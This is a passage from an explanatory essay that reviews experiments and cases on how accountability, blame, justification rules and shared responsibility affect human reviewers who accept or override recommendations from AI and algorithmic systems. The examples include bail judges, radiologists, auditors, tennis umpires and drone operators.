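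The clearest evidence against the theory comes from *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024). Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. All then rated how much they blamed the judge.

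The first study pooled two samples totaling 2,765 people. Participants blamed the judge about 9% more when the judge had followed the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver. They also blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The differences were small, and a second study on a new sample found no significant difference in blame between judges with and without the algorithm's advice.

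| Experiment | Decided alone | Followed bad advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors, missed brain bleed | 56% sided with the plaintiff | 50% | Nearly 75% |
| Leib and colleagues, selfish behaviour | Baseline | Less punishment | More punishment |
| Ozer and colleagues, first study | Baseline | 9% more blame | 6% more blame |
| Ozer and colleagues, second study | Baseline | No significant difference | No significant difference |

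Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that opposing reactions cancelled each other out. People who generally trusted experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm's advice, while people with less trust in experts blamed the judge less. Some participants also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, because they thought the judge had abandoned the duty to exercise independent judgement.

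The difference between the two mistakes may also explain why jurors reacted more strongly than the participants in the drunk-driving study. The bleed was already visible on the scan, and the AI's finding suggested that a careful radiologist could have seen it. The drunk driver's next accident was in the future, so an algorithm's correct prediction is weaker evidence of what the judge should have known. If this explanation is right, rejecting an AI's advice would carry the most risk of blame for reviewers who look for something already present, such as a tumour or a forged document.

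These experiments all measured the general public's reactions, but a benefits officer or claims handler usually answers to a supervisor, who may have chosen the AI system or may have to deal with complaints. Reviewers also respond to the blame they expect, so an official who believes following the algorithm is safe will follow it to protect themselves, even if the public would not forgive the mistake.

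### When the AI's result stays on file

A small experiment tested whether radiologists themselves respond to the risk of blame. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the experimenters had chosen but presented as the output of AI programs. Twelve of the 90 results were wrong.

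In one session the experimenters told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In another they said the results would stay on file, so anyone who checked later could see when a radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

| Radiologists' errors on cases the AI got wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up, when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
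| Missed cancer, when the AI wrongly reported a normal X-ray | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists made more errors of both kinds when the result stayed on file, as the cover theory predicts. Only the difference in unnecessary follow-ups was statistically significant, and the analysis covered five radiologists. With eight such X-rays each, 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions out of 40. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue them, so a real record might have a larger effect.

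Most of the harm came simply from seeing the AI's wrong result. Even when the radiologists believed nobody would keep a record of the AI's opinion, they missed about a quarter of the cancers it had called normal. Those errors probably reflect ordinary automation bias rather than fear of blame for disagreeing.

### Rules that demand reasons only for overrides

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. This makes agreeing easier as well as safer, even if the organisation asks only because overrides are unusual and it might learn from them.

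The blame calculation can include the burden of explaining an override. If the time and worry of writing the explanation are as bad for the reviewer as *c* units of blame, overriding is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (*O* + *c*) / (*A* + *O*). Suppose either mistake brings 10 units of blame and *c* is 4. The threshold then rises from 50% to 70%, even though the blame for a wrong override hasn't changed. If *c* is greater than the blame for a wrong agreement, a reviewer who only wants to avoid trouble will never override, even when certain that the AI is wrong.

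Poland's system for profiling unemployed people came close to protecting staff from blame when they agreed with it. From 2014, job centres used a computer system that assigned each person to one of three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, and people in the third profile, around 30% of the total, were offered little in practice. Staff could change the result, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that staff who did so had to type a justification, and that the system logged the change.

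AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that staff overrode fewer than 1 in 100 results. The main reason was a lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

The low rate did not mean that staff trusted the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff were also unlikely to be blamed for wrongly agreeing with the system, because the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had reached its result or to challenge that result, although many complained under general administrative law. In the blame table's terms, staff risked little by wrongly agreeing, while overriding took effort and carried risk. The government decided to scrap the system after Poland's Constitutional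 Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used.

Low override rates can also conceal disagreement. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study the same job centres. They found that staff who were critical of the algorithm sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. This was possible because staff had to match people's spoken answers to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A staff member who wanted a different profile could, in principle, choose a different option. The record would then show an accepted recommendation, although it was based on altered information, which is worse for an auditor than an honest override.

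The Polish case cannot show how much of the reluctance came from the justification rule, because staff were also short of time and worried about their supervisors. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) attributes how staff supervised the algorithm to a combination of policy, organisation, professional attitudes and technology. Kentucky judges also had to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation, yet they often departed from it. They only had to say a few words, and they had much more independence than job centre clerks.

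An organisation could remove the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree with the AI or override it. In the example above, if agreeing also takes 4 units of effort, the threshold returns to 50%. To save time, the organisation could ask for reasons in only a random sample of decisions, as long as it samples agreements and overrides at the same rate and tells reviewers so.

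### Reasons supplied by the AI

Asking reviewers for reasons both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree works less well if the AI has already written the reasons for agreeing. Many current systems provide a rationale with each recommendation, partly so that reviewers can spot weak reasoning, but a reviewer can also copy that rationale into the file.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the effect of such rationales. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only its recommendations, and others also saw a written rationale for each one.

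Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Compared with recommendations alone, the rationales increased agreement but did not improve the quality of decisions. Both groups with AI still did better than the evaluators without it. Lane and colleagues found signs that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

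Rationales might increase agreement because they supply a ready-made justification. Someone who follows the AI can repeat its reasons if asked, while someone who disagrees has to write their own and explain what is wrong with the AI's. This is an inference from the blame table. The experiment did not test it, since it did not vary whether evaluators expected to justify their decisions. Lane and colleagues instead suggest that evaluators treated a persuasive and consistent story as a sign of a good recommendation, which could happen even if nobody ever asked them for a reason.

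A further experiment could test the inference by giving half of the evaluators rationales and, independently, telling half that they will have to defend their decisions. If rationales work as ready-made justifications, they should increase agreement more among evaluators who expect to defend their decisions. If rationales work only by persuading people, their effect should be about the same in both groups, or smaller among accountable evaluators, who may read them more critically. The experiment would also need to include wrong recommendations with convincing rationales, since agreement is harmful only when the AI is wrong.

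## When accountable people reject good advice

Accountable reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct recommendations. If they expect to be questioned about every error they let through, rejecting more of the system's output may seem careful. But most systems are right far more often than they are wrong, so reviewers have many more chances to reject good advice than to catch bad advice.

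### How fewer commission errors can lower accuracy

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 900 of them are right. The figures in the table are invented.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Reviewers not accountable | Reviewers accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 20 | 80 |
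| Correct decisions | 920 | 890 |

Accountability halves the commission errors here, but total accuracy falls from 92% to 89% because reviewers also override 60 more correct recommendations. The organisation would now do better without reviewers, since the system alone is right 90% of the time. If the organisation counted only the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted, it would conclude that accountability had worked.

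Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are right, and suppose accountability raises the rate at which reviewers override wrong recommendations by *w* percentage points and the rate at which they override right ones by *c*. Accuracy improves only if (1 − *r*) × *w* is greater than *r* × *c*. If the system is right 90% of the time, *w* must be more than nine times *c*. In the example, *w* is 30 and *c* is 6.7, a ratio of only about four and a half, so accuracy falls. If the system were right 60% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy by 8 points.

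This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often are not.

Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes two changes that could produce such figures. Sensitivity is how well reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before overriding one. Careful checking should improve sensitivity, while fear of letting an error through may only lower the criterion.

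### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The harm from overriding an algorithm depends on how good the overrides are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the quality of bail judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and recommended release or detention. The judges often disagreed with it.

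Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate those outcomes from the defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share, so that a judge did not look worse than the algorithm merely for being more lenient.

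When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Counting overrides therefore would not have identified the better judges.

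Angelova and colleagues did not vary accountability, so their results do not show that it causes bad overrides, only the potential harm if it makes reviewers override more without making them better at it. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. This had no detectable effect on misconduct at a given release rate. The researchers describe the judges' response as an overreaction to a vivid event, but a judge who had become more afraid of blame would behave the same way.

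### Auditors with a formula for rating bonds

Robert Ashton, an accounting researcher, tested more directly how pressure affects people who have good advice. In Ashton (1990), *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, 182 auditors predicted bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Some had the output of a statistical formula to help them. Some also had an incentive to do well, received feedback, or had to justify their predictions.

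Hayes (2006) summarises Ashton's results in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision*, a dissertation on why auditors use decision aids. Each kind of pressure made the predictions of auditors without the formula more accurate and consistent. Auditors who had the formula and faced no pressure relied on it to some extent. Adding any of the pressures made them rely on it less, and their predictions became less accurate and consistent. The subtitle of Ashton's paper calls these effects paradoxical because the same pressures helped one group and harmed the other.

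In a smaller experiment that Ashton published in 1992, 59 auditors did a similar task, and both justification and the formula improved accuracy. Despite the apparent contradiction, these results are compatible with the 1990 ones if no group had both treatments. Hayes describes the treatments as separate, with one group having to justify its predictions and another having the formula. Justification helped auditors without the formula in both experiments, and the harm in 1990 came from combining the two.

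Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, found a milder version of the same pattern. Having to justify every decision improved people's performance when they had no aid. When they had one, it neither improved their performance nor made them agree with the aid more, but it also did not cause the harm that Ashton found.

People who expect to be questioned may reject good advice because they do more of their own analysis. This helps when it replaces a quick guess, but it can do harm when it replaces a formula that predicts better than they do. Professional norms may add to the effect. Hayes notes that auditors' code of conduct forbids them to subordinate their judgement to others, and interprets "others" to include decision aids. An auditor who has to explain a rating may therefore feel safer defending their own reasoning than saying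 they followed a formula.

Penalties can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Boatsman and colleagues (1997), which Hayes also describes, 118 auditors judged the likelihood of fraud by a company's managers and chose an audit plan with the help of a computerised checklist. When the experimenters introduced penalties, the auditors deliberately moved away from the checklist's recommendation. Penalties prevented this only when they applied to both too much and too little auditing, or specifically to overriding the checklist.

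But higher stakes do not always lead auditors to reject advice. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. According to earlier research cited in the paper, jurors treat an audit firm's decision aid as its internal standard and hold auditors who depart far from it more liable. Ashton's auditors had a formula, but Hayes does not suggest that anyone would have treated it as a standard they had to meet.

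### The amount of pressure and the quality of the aid

Gomaa and colleagues (2011), in *Decision aid reliance*, examined whether people's response to pressure depends on how strong it is and how good the aid is. They randomly assigned each of 403 students one of four levels of pressure to perform and an aid that was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable.

At most levels of the aid's reliability, reliance on it rose to a peak as pressure grew, and further pressure could then reduce it. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that pressure arousal theory explains this pattern better than pressure-induced rationality, the rival theory they tested. The exception was the 90% reliable aid, for which pressure arousal theory explained behaviour less well.

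This could help explain why experiments on pressure disagree. Two experiments that raise pressure by the same amount could get opposite results if one starts below the peak and the other close to it. However, this experiment had 20 combinations of pressure and reliability, with only about 20 students in each, so its estimates of where the peaks fall are imprecise.

### Reporting a house price to a lender

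Accountability made people rely more on an algorithm in an experiment reported in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023). The researchers asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Half were deciding whether to sell it, and the others were reporting its value on a small business loan application that a loan officer would review.

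Participants made an estimate, received advice from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final figure. The advice was always 6% below the participant's first estimate. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards it, from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely).

Among participants told nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, those deciding whether to sell moved 53% of the way towards its estimate, and those applying for a loan moved 72%. For example, someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would have received an estimate of $282,000 and settled on about $290,500 as a seller or $287,000 as a loan applicant.

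Other participants read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate. This raised sellers' reliance on the algorithm from 0.53 to 0.65, but made no significant difference to loan applicants, whose reliance was 0.70. It raised loan applicants' reliance on the estate agent from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues had expected this contrast. They argue that accountable people examine an adviser more critically, and that a 90% accuracy rate draws their attention to the 10% of cases in which an algorithm fails.

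Unexpectedly, loan applicants relied on the algorithm more when they knew nothing about its accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people who have to report a figure want to look objective, and they think of algorithms as unbiased. In a further experiment with 101 people, 54% chose the algorithm over the estate agent when their goal was an objective estimate, compared with 37% when their goal was an accurate one.

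The loan application differed from the sale in more than accountability. An owner who hopes to sell has a reason to resist a low valuation, while a loan applicant may worry that a high one looks dishonest. The difference in pressure was also modest, with loan applicants rating their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 7 and sellers rating theirs at 3.44. Because the house had no true price, we can't tell whether relying on the algorithm made the final estimates more or less accurate.

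### Interfering with a system that performs better

Some people reject good advice even when nobody will ask them to explain themselves. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) paired 60 engineering students for a simulated factory inspection. One student in each pair, the actor, decided whether items were intact or defective while the other watched.

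Students had to judge whether each item was defective, and the only evidence they could see was the height of a rectangle. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles, but the heights overlapped with those of sound items, so students could not do the task well on their own. An alert system also classified each item. Each student who did the task worked with two systems, one about as accurate as a person judging the rectangles and one much better. Forty per cent of the items were defective.

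The researchers measured how much of each decision came from the actor rather than the system. If *X* is the actor's choice and *Y* is the system's signal, the actor's share is *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share is 0 if the signal fully predicts the choice, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the choice at all.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
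| Items the system classified correctly | 69% | 87% |
| Best possible share for the actor | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured share | 81% | 49% |

The actors relied more on the better system than on the weaker one, but still contributed about four times as much as they should have. Based on the average response rates in the paper, about 81% of their decisions with the better system were correct, compared with the 87% they could have reached by always following it. The same calculation for the weaker system gives about 69%, which is what the system would have achieved alone, so the actors' interference reduced accuracy only when the system was better than they were.

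Actors in an earlier experiment had behaved in almost the same way without observers, so this was not a reaction to being watched. However, the observers in the later experiment were fellow students who had no power over the actors and asked them no questions.

The observers' views are more relevant to accountability. Both students rated the actor's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. With the better system, observers gave an average rating of 3.1 and actors gave 2.5. Observers' ratings also differed less between the two systems. In an earlier study by the same group, factory managers held control room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

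Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame people who were right to trust a system that happened to fail. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because the students rated contributions, not blame. But if managers do judge this way, they give their staff a reason to interfere even more, because the best defence after a failure would be evidence that they had used their own judgement.

### Umpires whose calls can be overturned

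In professional sport, electronic systems check officials' decisions after they are made. The officials' work shows how experienced people respond when a machine can expose their mistakes in public, although they get no advice to accept or reject.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies men's professional tennis before and after 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on a large screen where the ball landed. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of officials' initial calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it.

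Review changed which mistakes officials made. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The error rate for all balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower with review, but the difference was not statistically significant.

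Wrongly calling a ball out causes officials more trouble than wrongly calling it in. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the ball was out and the point is normally settled. But an "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. Officials appear to have avoided wrongly calling balls out. Within matches, they also adjusted their later calls more after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it overturned an "in" call.

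The tournaments with review took place later and were not chosen at random, so something other than review may have contributed to the change. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the change was about two thirds as large and no longer statistically significant.

A more recent comparison comes from baseball. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal to an automated system when they disagreed with an umpire about whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area where it counts against the batter. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026 in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. They found that the boundary umpires applied moved towards the automated one by more than earlier trends would predict, while their consistency in applying it mostly continued its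 existing trend. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not reliably last into the next game.

In both sports, the clearest change was in the officials' criterion for making a call, with little sign that they had become better at seeing where the ball went. Baseball umpires may have been right to change their criterion, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. In tennis, the rules for calling a ball in or out stayed the same, so the shift looks more like self-protection.

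### When accountability leads to deference and when to rejection

Accountable people seem to avoid whichever choice they would find harder to explain, and that depends partly on what their audience can see. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had to justify only their disagreements with the aid agreed with it more, while those who had to justify every decision did not. The radiologists who thought the AI's results would stay on file, where others could see any disagreement, also leaned slightly towards agreeing.

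People seem to rely less on AI when others can see that reliance. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments that Almog published in 2025. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even though what others thought of them didn't affect their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

Whether accountable people follow advice also depends on what their audience thinks of the system. Kentucky's judges could defend agreeing with a recommendation the legislature had backed. The auditors in Ashton's 1990 experiment had a professional duty to use their own judgement, so following a formula could look like failing to do their job.

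Stronger accountability pressure sometimes makes people more likely to reject good advice, though the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues suggests that this happens less when the aid is very reliable. Telling people how reliable the aid is may not be enough to prevent it, since telling loan applicants that an algorithm was 90% reliable did not increase their trust in it.

These conclusions come mostly from comparing experiments that differed in task, participants, quality of advice and other ways. A better test would give everyone the same task and aid. Some participants would be told that a supervisor will see when they disagreed with the aid, and others that the supervisor will see how much they relied on it. If people avoid whatever is hardest to explain, the first group should follow more of the aid's wrong recommendations and the second should reject more of its correct ones.

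## Sharing the check with a colleague or with the machine

Most of the reviewers described so far worked alone with a system. In many workplaces, several people handle the same case, and important decisions often need a second person's approval. A second reviewer adds another chance to catch an error, but may also make each reviewer feel less responsible for missing one. This diffusion of responsibility, whether the task is shared with a colleague or a machine, is the main reason to expect that naming one reviewer as responsible would help.

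### Why people do less when they share a task

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an overview from an open-science project, explains that people do less if they think nobody will recognise their contribution or that the group doesn't need it. In her NASA report, Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task closer to monitoring automation.

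Naming one reviewer makes that person's contribution visible but may not make it feel necessary, since the reviewer can still assume that a colleague or an accurate AI system has already found any problem. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues) uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without analysing them.

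Researchers at the University of Münster have found, in the laboratory and in real workplaces, that people sometimes work harder in a group than alone, especially when they feel that others depend on them. Two reviewers might feel this way if each checks a different part of a file, but they have less reason to if both check the whole file, because each can rely on the other.

### Two-person crews in the flight simulator

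Skitka's experiment with 144 students, which also tested training, compared 48 people flying alone with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both crew members that they were responsible for monitoring.

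The crews did no better than the people flying alone. Across the whole experiment, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

A second crew member should have greatly reduced omission errors. If two people each miss 31% of events (1.85 out of six) and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same event about 10% of the time. A crew would then make about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. With 48 crews and 48 people flying alone, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a drop that large.

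Skitka's group counted each crew's errors but did not measure how often each member checked the instruments, so the result does not show that the crew members were loafing. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, and both members may have missed the same events because those events were hard to notice. A co-pilot who saw that a directive was wrong also had to speak up before the pilot obeyed it.

Mosier and colleagues tested 48 airline pilots in a parallel study, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), and found that automation bias persisted in professional crews too. However, Skitka notes that the simulation included only two-person crews, so it cannot show whether the pilots would have made more or fewer errors alone.

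### Two people monitoring the same system

Later experiments in Berlin measured how often each person checked. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process checked it less than people working alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. But the people working alone checked almost everything, so the experiment could not show whether two people together would do better than one.

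*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) made that comparison. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. While doing two other tasks, they monitored a system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. The experimenters told participants the system was quite reliable but not perfect, although it never failed.

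Some participants were told that they alone were responsible for all three tasks. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, that both were responsible for its safety, and that only their team performance would count. A partition kept them from seeing each other's screens.

| Arrangement | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
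| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125 |
| Both combined, if each had checked as often as someone working alone (calculated) | 137 |

The combined figure counts a diagnosis as checked if at least one member of the pair checked it. Each member of a pair checked about a quarter less than a person working alone, and the gap grew over time. Together, the pairs covered slightly more than one person did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the whole benefit of a second person. Their averages suggest a smaller loss, since the pairs gained about 13 of the roughly 25 checks they could have gained. The experiment had too few participants to show whether the benefit disappeared entirely or only in part.

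Members of pairs did not report feeling less motivated or less liable than people working alone, so an organisation that relied on a staff survey would have missed the drop in checking.

Two of the Berlin studies come close to testing accountability within a shared task. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, randomly assigned 46 people to work alone, to share the monitoring, or to share it knowing that the experimenters would track each person's performance and report it to them afterwards. People who shared the task without being tracked checked the least and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

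*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) repeated the comparison in two experiments. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The two members of such a team together found no more failures than one person working alone. Team members who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams began to outperform individuals.

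This is good evidence that people work harder on a shared task when someone will know what each of them did. But the participants expected feedback, which is not the same as having to justify their decisions. They might have checked more because they were curious about their own results or wanted to do better than their partner.

### A robot that inspects first

Someone who reviews an AI's output is in a similar position to a colleague who checks second. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), people checked the quality of chemical products after another person had checked them. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

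*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes that experiment, which tested whether the same thing happens when a robot goes first. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images were blurred except in a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of each board the students had looked at.

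One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly marked the defects in red, and had to find any it had missed. The experimenters had actually prepared the marks. These were perfect for the first three quarters of the task, but in the last quarter the experimenters left five of the 24 defects unmarked.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt for the task.

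The students with the robot may have carried out the search while paying less attention to what they saw. If so, an organisation that hopes to make reviewers accountable for their checking has a problem, because its records would show that inattentive reviewers had opened everything and taken their time. And if these students already felt as responsible as people working alone, telling them they were personally responsible might have made little difference.

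The difference might also have nothing to do with shared responsibility. The robot had made no mistakes for about an hour before its first miss, so the students had good reason to trust it. They had also had less practice at finding defects, because every defect they had seen until then was already marked, while the other group had been working unaided. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which does not test whether the students with the robot did better.

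The robot still improved the overall result. In the last quarter of the task, it correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and the students found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22, assuming the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects over the whole task, equivalent to about 19 of 24.

Other experiments provide mixed evidence of social loafing with machines. In 2020 Onnasch and Panayotidis asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls, working alone, with another person or with a robot. People working with the robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags as the others and made no more mistakes. In the experiments in *Idle Minds*, a study of teams of people and AI, the effect of AI on social loafing also varied.

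### When the reviewer has only one option

A reviewer may be the only person in charge and still have little control over the decision. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when an AI has removed some or all of their choices.

The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that flew itself. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the drone handed control to the participant. The screen then showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or only from the four, two or one that remained after an AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

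In the first nine flights, the safe action was always available. On the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participants did, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. The one-action group also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, understood it or could have foreseen it. It is less clear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

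Participants given only one action could still reject it, though Faas and colleagues describe this as a pseudo-choice because rejecting the action could not save the drone. Participants rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

A named reviewer can be in the same position. Suppose a claims handler can approve an AI's recommendation or send it back, but a returned case reappears the next day with the same recommendation. The handler is named on a decision they cannot change. If the drone result applies here, the handler will not feel very responsible, and naming them may do little except provide a scapegoat. Giving the handler the power to change the decision, or to pass the case to someone who can, would probably matter more than naming them.

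Participants felt as responsible with two options as with six, which is encouraging because it suggests that an AI can rule out bad options without making people feel less responsible. But participants could feel responsible without having control. On the last flight, none of them could have prevented the crash, whether they had one action or six. An organisation could exploit this by giving reviewers a useless second option, and they might then accept blame for outcomes they could not change.

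The experiment also provides little evidence about checking. Participants with one action decided faster and made better decisions in the first nine flights, but they had no other action to choose and the AI had always left them the right one. To test whether feeling less responsible makes people miss more errors, an experiment would need an AI that sometimes leaves only a wrong action when rejecting it would help.

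Everyone in the experiment also had to answer three written questions about their reasoning after each decision. The one-action group felt less responsible even though its members had explained themselves ten times. Every group answered the questions, so we can't tell whether explaining made any difference, but it was clearly not enough to make up for the lack of choice.

### Naming one person in a group

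The Berlin experiments show that people can check less when they share the work. This does not mean that naming one person as responsible would restore the effort, because none of the studies described here compares teams that share responsibility with teams in which one named person answers for the result.

The closest comparison to naming one responsible reviewer in a team is the 2016 experiment, in which some people were told they were the only responsible operator. They checked more than members of a pair did, but they also had no partner to rely on, whereas a named reviewer in a real team still has colleagues looking at the same cases. The flight-simulator experiment didn't test this either, because it made people accountable for their accuracy without comparing one named person with a group.

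Naming one person as responsible could also lead the others to check less. Suppose two reviewers share responsibility and each independently checks 60% of cases. They both skip the same case 16% of the time (40% of 40%), so together they cover 84%. If the organisation then names one of them, suppose that reviewer checks 80% of cases and the other, who no longer expects to be questioned, checks 20%. They would still both skip the same case 16% of the time (20% of 80%), so coverage would stay at 84%.

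If each of them instead checked 80% of cases, they would cover 96%. The results on individual feedback suggest that recording what each reviewer checked and missed, and discussing it with each of them separately, could bring them closer to this. This would work less well in some settings. The students inspecting circuit boards had apparently looked at almost everything, so a record of their checking would have given no warning. Only cases with known errors would have revealed how much they were missing.

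## How workload and rare errors limit checking

Even a reviewer who is solely accountable for a decision has limited time, and most of the output they check will be correct. A simple model shows how both facts limit the effect of accountability.

### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Suppose reviewers care only about their own time and about staying out of trouble. It is then in their interest to check an item if

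*e* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one
- *q* is the chance that someone later traces a missed error to the reviewer
- *L* is what the reviewer then loses, in minutes of work they would do to avoid it
- *c* is the number of minutes a check takes.

The left-hand side is the longest check worth the reviewer's time. The table gives this length for a reviewer whose checks find 80% of errors and who would work 6,000 minutes, or twelve and a half working days, to avoid the blame for a missed error. The model is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented.

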